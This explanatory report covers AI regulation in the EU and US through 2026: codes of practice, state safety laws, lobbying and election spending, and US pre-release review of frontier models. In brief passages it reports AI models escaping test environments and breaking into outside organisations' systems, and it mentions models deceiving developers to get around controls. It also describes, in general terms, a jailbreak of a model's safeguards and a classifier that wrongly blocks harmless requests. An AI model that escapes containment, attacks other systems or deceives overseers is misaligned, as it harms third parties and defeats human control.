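Kaplan did not name the measures he meant. Outside testing is a good one to check, because it is costly and the Code is specific about it. Article 55 of the Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to "perform model evaluation", including adversarial testing, but does not mention outsiders. A non-binding explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act refers to "internal or independent external testing". A company could reasonably read this as permission to do all the testing itself. Under the Code, signers must include outside testing unless one of the two exceptions applies.

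The Code also requires a company to send the AI Office a report without being asked, whereas the Act requires it to have documentation of its tests ready in case the office asks for it. Meta was therefore right that the Code contains obligations the Act does not spell out.

But Article 56 of the Act says that codes of practice should cover the measures and procedures for assessing and managing systemic risks, and a code that only repeated the Act would be useless. The European Commission says that the Code "further specifies" the Act's requirements. Independent testing is also one way to meet the Act's existing duty to evaluate the model, and a company that prefers another way can decline to sign. "Far beyond the scope" is therefore an exaggeration, at least for this measure. Meta's complaint may be stronger on copyright, where the Act requires a policy for complying with the law and the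 Code adds steps to stop models from producing infringing content.

Kaplan's point about legal uncertainty is weaker, because a company that refuses to sign faces more of it. The Code does leave important words open to interpretation, such as "acceptable" risk, and the Commission could disagree with a signer's reading. But the Act is vaguer still, and a company that has only the Act to follow must guess which other methods the Commission will accept.

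### The delay that industry asked for

In early July 2025, a week before the Code came out, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the Act's duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems, meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing. The Commission replied that there would be no pause. Mistral's chief executive signed the letter, and his company later signed the Code.

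In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay after all, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The amendments to the AI Act took effect in July 2026, days before the main high-risk rules were due to apply. They postponed those rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and delayed the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Providers of AI systems already on the market also got four more months to add machine-readable marks to generated content. The Omnibus also banned apps that create sexual images of people without their consent.

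The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged, and enforcement began on schedule, so Meta got no relief from the rules it had criticised. The Omnibus mainly helped the many companies that build or use high-risk systems, including the large technology firms in some of their other businesses.

The evidence that lobbying caused the delay is circumstantial. The Commission granted part of industry's public request four months after refusing it. Shortly before the proposal, the Financial Times reported that officials were considering changes under pressure from technology companies and the Trump administration. Bertuzzi says the administration had already accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed to comply with the high-risk rules were late, which was true. National authorities weren't ready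 either. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for enforcement. Some delay was likely even without lobbying. The pressure may have affected its length, but no public document shows by how much.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

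On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office is small for this job. According to Pisonero Hernández, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect.

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave to independent assessors and how they monitored use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission chose companies that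 had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. A company that does not answer can receive a second request and then a fine.

The most serious cases so far involve OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which signed the Code. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. One of Anthropic's models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told the developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A week later Google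 said that a Gemini model had also got into three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By late November the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not announced a fine or a restriction on any general-purpose model.

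The Act may not cover the two companies' incidents, which happened during tests, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's "development". Stanciuc reports that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, though some lawyers reject that reading. The Code's signers promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, so OpenAI and Anthropic may find it harder than a non-signer would to argue that the Commission has no authority over their internal tests. If so, Meta avoided a legal disadvantage by refusing to sign.

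The companies are unlikely to avoid fines by waiting. Draft rules from October would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

No public evidence suggests that the Commission has treated Meta more harshly than the companies that signed. It has not named the companies that received the August requests, and Meta did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether it was one of them. Virkkunen said that some developers got no safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. That might have favoured signers, who meet the AI Office regularly in a joint taskforce, but she did not say which developers she meant. The copyright requests depended on what a company had failed to publish or answer,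 and the investigations now in preparation concern two signers whose models broke into other organisations' systems. It will not be clear whether signing reduces a fine until the Commission imposes one.

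## How have companies fought and shaped American AI laws?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so the main legal fights over frontier models have taken place in the states. The California and New York legislatures each passed a bill that would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The laws that both states eventually adopted require companies to publish safety plans and report accidents, but let them decide whether to release a model. Several large companies also asked Congress for preemption, a federal law that would override state laws on the same matter. AI investors and executives put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 elections.

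### What California first demanded

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold, and cost more than $100 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers, before training a model, to protect it against skilled hackers, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol clear enough for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it.

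Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and testing, the company also had to:

- assess whether the model could cause or help to cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure
- record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them
- take reasonable care to add safeguards against such harm
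- take reasonable care to make the model's actions traceable to it.

If an unreasonable risk remained, the company could not release the model or put it to work internally. No official had to approve a launch, but the attorney general could sue afterwards. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that meant up to $10 million for a first violation.

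### Who opposed SB 1047

The technology industry lobbied intensely over California's SB 1047 because the bill would in effect have set a national standard, according to Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and Meta warned that the bill would make California a worse place to develop AI, as ThePrint reported. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wanted federal rules "rather than a patchwork of state laws", according to The Decoder, and the company warned that developers might leave the state. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024).

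Two developers took a different view. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said California should probably pass the bill. Anthropic had asked for amendments and got many of them. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom that August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Anthropic's letters had a clearer effect on the bill's text than the other companies' letters, which have received more attention.

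Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might prove as dangerous. He also objected that even harmless uses of a large model would face strict standards. Still, he said California should not wait for a catastrophe or for Congress before acting.

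That objection is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. SB 53 is even narrower, because it uses the same computing threshold and its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Perhaps Newsom cared less about a narrow scope once the duties were light. His veto message does not mention lobbying, and nobody has shown how much it influenced him.

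### What was gone from SB 53

Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to advise on a replacement. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener based SB 53 partly on their recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Written before training, to a legal standard of reasonable care | Published and followed, but the company chooses the standards |
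| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban, but a large developer publishes its risk assessments by launch |
| Shutdown | The company must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but the company says how far outsiders took part in its assessments |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
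| Cloud providers | Must check customers who could train a covered model | No requirement |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 still goes further than a voluntary commitment. Large developers can be fined for ignoring the safety plans they publish, which was not true of the plans that companies promised in Seoul. Large developers must also send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

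Before passing SB 53, legislators scaled it back "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill. They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors, who include some outside testers. They also narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that do actual harm. A loss of control now counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's models hurt nobody when they hacked Hugging Face, so a similar incident would be reportable only if it met another definition, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

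Anthropic supported SB 53, writing that the bill would legally require practices that Anthropic and several rivals already followed. OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a federal testing agreement. It got part of what it asked for, because California's emergency services office may accept an equally strict federal standard in place of the state's incident-reporting rules. Meta called the law a positive step. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. So did the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce.

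### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies would have had 72 hours to report an incident. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the maximum fines would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

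Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it to match SB 53. The changes removed the ban on release and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept the 72-hour deadline and added an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result while asking for a federal law.

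### Attempts to override the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject. This power, called preemption, can replace many state rules with one federal rule or remove them without replacing them.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep the ban, although Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, criticised it publicly. OpenAI had already asked the White House to protect companies from state laws if they cooperated with federal testers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ten-year ban too blunt and proposed a federal transparency standard that could later supersede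 state laws. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn, through the annual defence bill, and failed. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argued in December that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. Later that month President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a team to sue states over their AI laws. In the order he also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too onerous. Because a president cannot repeal state laws, Trump could only discourage states from passing them and have the Justice Department ask judges to strike them down. SB 53 therefore took effect three weeks later as planned.

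In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would replace state AI rules with federal ones. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Those laws probably include SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

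The state laws still stood when Democrats won control of Congress in the November election, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). From January 2027, any override will need Democratic votes.

### How good are the companies' arguments?

Companies worry about cost mainly because a vague legal duty is expensive to comply with. SB 1047 would have required them to take "reasonable care" against disasters that have never happened, with no settled standard for how much care was enough. A cautious lawyer might then delay a useful product for months. But the bill covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train, or very expensive modifications of them, and it required developers to consider industry practice and federal guidance. The cost argument is much weaker against SB 53, which lets companies set their own standards. Trade groups still objected that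 a paperwork error could cost $1 million, and they asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. This is a reasonable complaint about enforcement, but hardly a reason to have no law.

Opponents of a patchwork of state laws argue that a company trains one model for the whole country and cannot sensibly make 50 versions, so a single large state can set the rules for people who never voted for its legislators. So far, the differences between the two main laws, California's and New York's, are manageable. New York deliberately copied much of California's text, and a company that reports every incident to both states within 72 hours will usually meet both deadlines. The problem could get worse if more states pass their own laws. The risk of conflicting rules is a good argument for a single federal law, and Anthropic, which supported California's SB 53, agrees, but it does not justify overriding state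 laws when no federal rule exists.

Meta's concern about open-weight models was the most serious objection to SB 1047. The developer of such a model cannot control what users do with it, and so might be unable to show that it had taken reasonable care to prevent misuse. If developers stopped publishing, universities and small firms that rely on free models would lose them. The final bill partly addressed this concern by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled and by transferring the developer's duties to anyone who spent more than $10 million on substantial retraining. The original developer remained responsible for cheaper modifications. Supporters of the bill could reply that this was intended, because a model that becomes dangerous after cheap retraining is dangerous to publish. SB 53 avoids the dispute by requiring disclosure and letting companies decide whether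 to publish their models.

Companies also warn that rules slow American developers while Chinese ones carry on. The American lead is only a few months on some tasks, so a long delay could use up much of it. This is a reason not to ban releases, but SB 53 lets developers publish its required report on launch day. Some safety rules also protect the lead, such as SB 1047's requirement for strong security against the theft of model weights.

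### Opposition to any rule, or to this one?

A company that says it objects only to a particular bill is more credible if it also says what it would accept and then accepts it. Anthropic meets this standard because it asked for changes to SB 1047, cautiously supported the bill after lawmakers made many of them, and backed SB 53. OpenAI meets it in part. It proposed an alternative to SB 53 and welcomed the final law, but it had opposed SB 1047, arguing mainly that states should not regulate frontier models at all.

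The trade groups look more like opponents of AI laws in general. After legislators dropped the audits from SB 53 and cut the fine by 90%, the groups praised the amendments but still asked for more. They also complained that the law did not cover small developers of dangerous models, though they probably would not have welcomed a broader law.

The strongest evidence that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed rules in general is their support for the ten-year ban, which would have blocked good and bad state laws without a federal law to replace them. The companies may have expected Congress to write one later, but they would have had less reason to help it pass once the states could no longer act.

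### Money in the 2026 midterms

Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. These totals cover lobbying on all subjects, including privacy and children's safety for Meta, so they do not show how much each company spent on lobbying about AI.

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Two networks, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, received nearly all the attention.

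The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million and supports light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that more than $30 million of the PAC's money passed through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

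Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections. Meta set up its own committees to support state candidates of both parties. The New York Times reported that Meta had put $65 million into them by February 2026. That is more than four-fifths of what the AI super PACs spent on all their congressional races.

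The largest contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in which Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, ran. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and was not an opponent of regulation.

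After that the networks became more careful. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest late expenditure was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost.

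A network can advertise a high success rate by supporting safe candidates. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) gives the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future modelled itself on. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

### What the money changed

The clearest evidence of industry influence is in the text of SB 53, because the committee's analysis connects the cuts to opponents' concerns. Even in this case, nobody can separate the effect of paid lobbying from the effect of the opponents' arguments, some of which were good. Anthropic's public support probably also helped a narrower bill pass.

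The elections provide much less evidence. Bores might have lost without Leading the Future's advertisements, and he had more outside AI money behind him than against him. He told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". In November, Republicans were losing across the country and voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, so the defeats of candidates backed by AI money show that the money could not save them, but not that it lost them votes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

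Super PACs may have more influence by deterring new bills than by fighting those already introduced. The campaign against Bores could not undo the RAISE Act, which Hochul had signed six months earlier, but it showed other state legislators that a similar bill could make them targets too. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes punishing such lawmakers as one of the super PAC networks' aims. This effect could be large without showing up in a count of races won, because a legislator who quietly drops a bill leaves little evidence. Bores's defeat made the threat more credible, though legislators could also have noticed that the winner supported AI safety.

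## What happened when Washington began to review models before release?

In 2026, the Trump administration influenced the release dates of three of the most capable American models without any new law from Congress. It used testing agreements, an executive order, an export-control letter and private requests, and added a nonbinding accord in the autumn. On its first day in office, the administration had scrapped a Biden-era requirement that developers submit safety tests to the government (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

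### The testing agreements of May

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. It had already renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the president's AI Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, experts from other agencies can join the evaluations, and some testing can take place in classified settings.

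The announcement set no minimum period for testing, and gave one aim of the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements".

Within a week the Commerce Department had deleted the announcement from its website without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The testing continued, but CAISI was already in a weak position because the White House had removed its new head, Collin Burns, in April, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's hostility to that company.

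### An executive order with a 30-day window

While CAISI was signing its agreements, the White House was drafting an executive order on the same subject. The draft would have let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to selected partners. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The draft was milder than the "FDA for AI" some officials had spoken of, named after the agency that must approve new medicines before Americans can buy them.

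President Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May, and the White House had invited the heads of AI companies to watch. It cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, lobbied against the order overnight. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" on America's lead over China. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the version he signed on 2 June as nearly identical, except that the 90 days had become 30.

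Executive Order 14409 gave several agencies 60 days to set up a review, which included writing a classified benchmark to test how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic spying and protects government networks, would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model was likely to qualify, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would receive the model next.

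The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public might wait longer. The benchmark measures only hacking. The order does not include tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape its developer's control, though CAISI can study such risks under its own agreements.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or any other required approval. Sacks had wanted that clause because he feared that licensing would favour the largest companies. The clause only stops officials from treating that section as a source of licensing power. A later section preserves every power that agencies already had, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, which the department used ten days later.

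### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic launched two models on 9 June. Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations. Fable 5 was a public version of the same model, with safeguards meant to block its hacking abilities.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company would need a licence to give either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign citizen inside it, including Anthropic's own employees. The letter threatened criminal as well as civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not reliably tell American users from foreign ones at that scale, so it switched off both models for everybody.

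Officials acted after another company told them it had jailbroken the model, or found a way past its safeguards. Several reports identified the company as Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

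Anthropic thought the jailbreak was trivial. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any jailbreak. American officials, UK AISI and private firms had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock most of the model's hacking abilities at once.

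Anthropic also objected to the standard the directive implied. It suspected that no developer could make a model immune to jailbreaks, so recalling every model with a narrow weakness would stop nearly all launches. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by law and based on technical facts.

This is Anthropic's account of its own product, and the company had a lot of money at stake. The government has not published evidence that contradicts it. The argument about standards is stronger than the claim that this jailbreak was harmless, because outsiders can check the argument against what happened with other models. For example, UK AISI had also got past ChatGPT's safeguards, and ChatGPT stayed on sale.

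The two sides also disagree about what happened before the launch. The official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A person close to Anthropic said the government had tested and approved Fable 5, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Both could be right if one office cleared the model and another later became alarmed. No published rule said who could clear a model, so Anthropic would have had trouble knowing which office to believe.

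Some critics saw the directive as further punishment of Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted earlier in the year over limits on the military use of its models. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". Others thought Anthropic had brought the directive on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that a firm that keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually persuade a government of it. The later request to OpenAI counts somewhat against the punishment theory, because the administration had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI and still restricted its model.

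### The legal basis

Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export even inside the United States, which is why the letter applied to Anthropic's own staff.

The letter relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Such a notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, is private and takes effect without a public rule.

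The department had often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip equipment, usually to stop sales to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because the letter covered every foreigner in the world. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the choice of regulation odd, since the rule concerns military intelligence users from a limited set of countries, a group that does not obviously include a Canadian programmer in Seattle.

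The department could answer that a ban on Chinese intelligence officers alone would have been useless because Anthropic did not know who its users were. That is a serious reply, but it would justify the same order against any capable model that a company sells online.

On 18 June, a group of members of Congress also asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 act requires before officials classify something as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review was necessary. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not need to approve "is informed" letters. This is a stronger defence of using the regulation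 than of using the act. Anthropic obeyed the letter and the controls lasted only 18 days, so the legal questions remain unresolved.

### The terms on which access returned

Lutnick eased the controls on the models in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. About 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

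In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if the company broke its promises. These promises fall between voluntary commitments and binding rules. No statute required them, but the government could punish Anthropic for breaking them by cutting off its foreign customers again.

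Anthropic also changed the safeguards by training a new classifier, a program that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs*. When the classifier blocks a request, an older and weaker model answers it. However, the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

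Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the shutdown. Their opinion does not prove that the directive was wrong, since a strong system can still have one serious flaw, but it makes the lack of any published government assessment harder to defend.

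It is unclear how much CAISI's work mattered to the decision. When members of Congress asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler replied that the action "wasn't based on a phone call" and pointed to CAISI as the place where the department assesses models (S&P Global, 2026). According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown but had little influence on what followed. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among advisers, in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access. Kessler had an obvious reason to present the decision as technical, and the quick reversal after senior officials stepped in fits Transformer's account better.

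### OpenAI's staggered launch

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 at the end of June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" abilities, and that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

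OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a limited preview of the three GPT-5.6 models, of which Sol was the most capable. It sent the government the names of customers and received feedback on them, and it expected to add more customers the following week. The government had asked for this staged release and helped to choose the first users.

OpenAI's own tests placed Sol below the level the company classes as critical, because the model had found the beginnings of attacks on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but had not produced one that worked. OpenAI had also used 700,000 hours of chip time to attack its own safeguards, and it used the preview for two more weeks of human testing. The delay therefore had some safety value, although nobody has published what the extra tests found.

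In July, after CAISI had done further tests and OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, the company announced a public launch. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for the launch. Axios added to the story a statement by a White House official disputing this: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said companies alone decide when to release their models, and cited the June order's clause on licensing.

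The statement is correct about the law, since OpenAI had received no directive, but it is less convincing as a description of events. OpenAI had submitted its customers' names for approval, said openly that it did not want this to become the normal process, and held back its general release while tests and meetings continued. Critics called the arrangement an improvised licensing system. They worried mainly that a company the government turned down would have no published criteria to cite and nobody to appeal to.

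### The framework that only companies saw

On 4 August the White House showed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies the voluntary framework that the June order had called for. The companies accepted it. The administration decided not to publish it, so the public knows about it from people who attended the meetings.

According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, a model counts as covered if it is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define the last two terms. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review and encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release. During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses it.

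The framework also limits employees' access to the model during the review. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) interprets this to mean that a company's own staff could not use the model freely while officials examined it. If so, the rule would slow internal use for a month, but only at the end of development. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased model that its staff were still testing, so a review of nearly finished products would have come too late to prevent it.

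The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is published, but the government could still have offered to test American ones beforehand. The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, although a voluntary American scheme could hardly have covered them anyway.

Developers of open-weight models disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. They avoid a possible month-long delay, which may let them catch up with the leaders. However, some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. A company that the White House did not invite in August could not find out whether it was allowed to submit a model.

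### Who objected to the secrecy

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) organised their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), whose signatories included the progressive Center for American Progress and the libertarian-leaning Americans for Prosperity. They argued that a government with first access to powerful models could also restrict everyone else's access, and that the public needed to know how it would use that power. They also argued that if only the largest companies knew what was in the framework, those companies might find it easier to shape the rules in their own favour, and that Congress needed to see the framework if it was to write a law on the same subject.

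Critics wanted different remedies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, thought the government had taken too much power. He called the scheme "de facto licensing" and thought it could prove more burdensome than anything the Biden administration had done. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who had helped to draft the federal preemption bill in June, thought the government had given that power to the wrong body, and wanted a civilian agency to oversee AI in public view. Both thought that outsiders should be able to read the rules.

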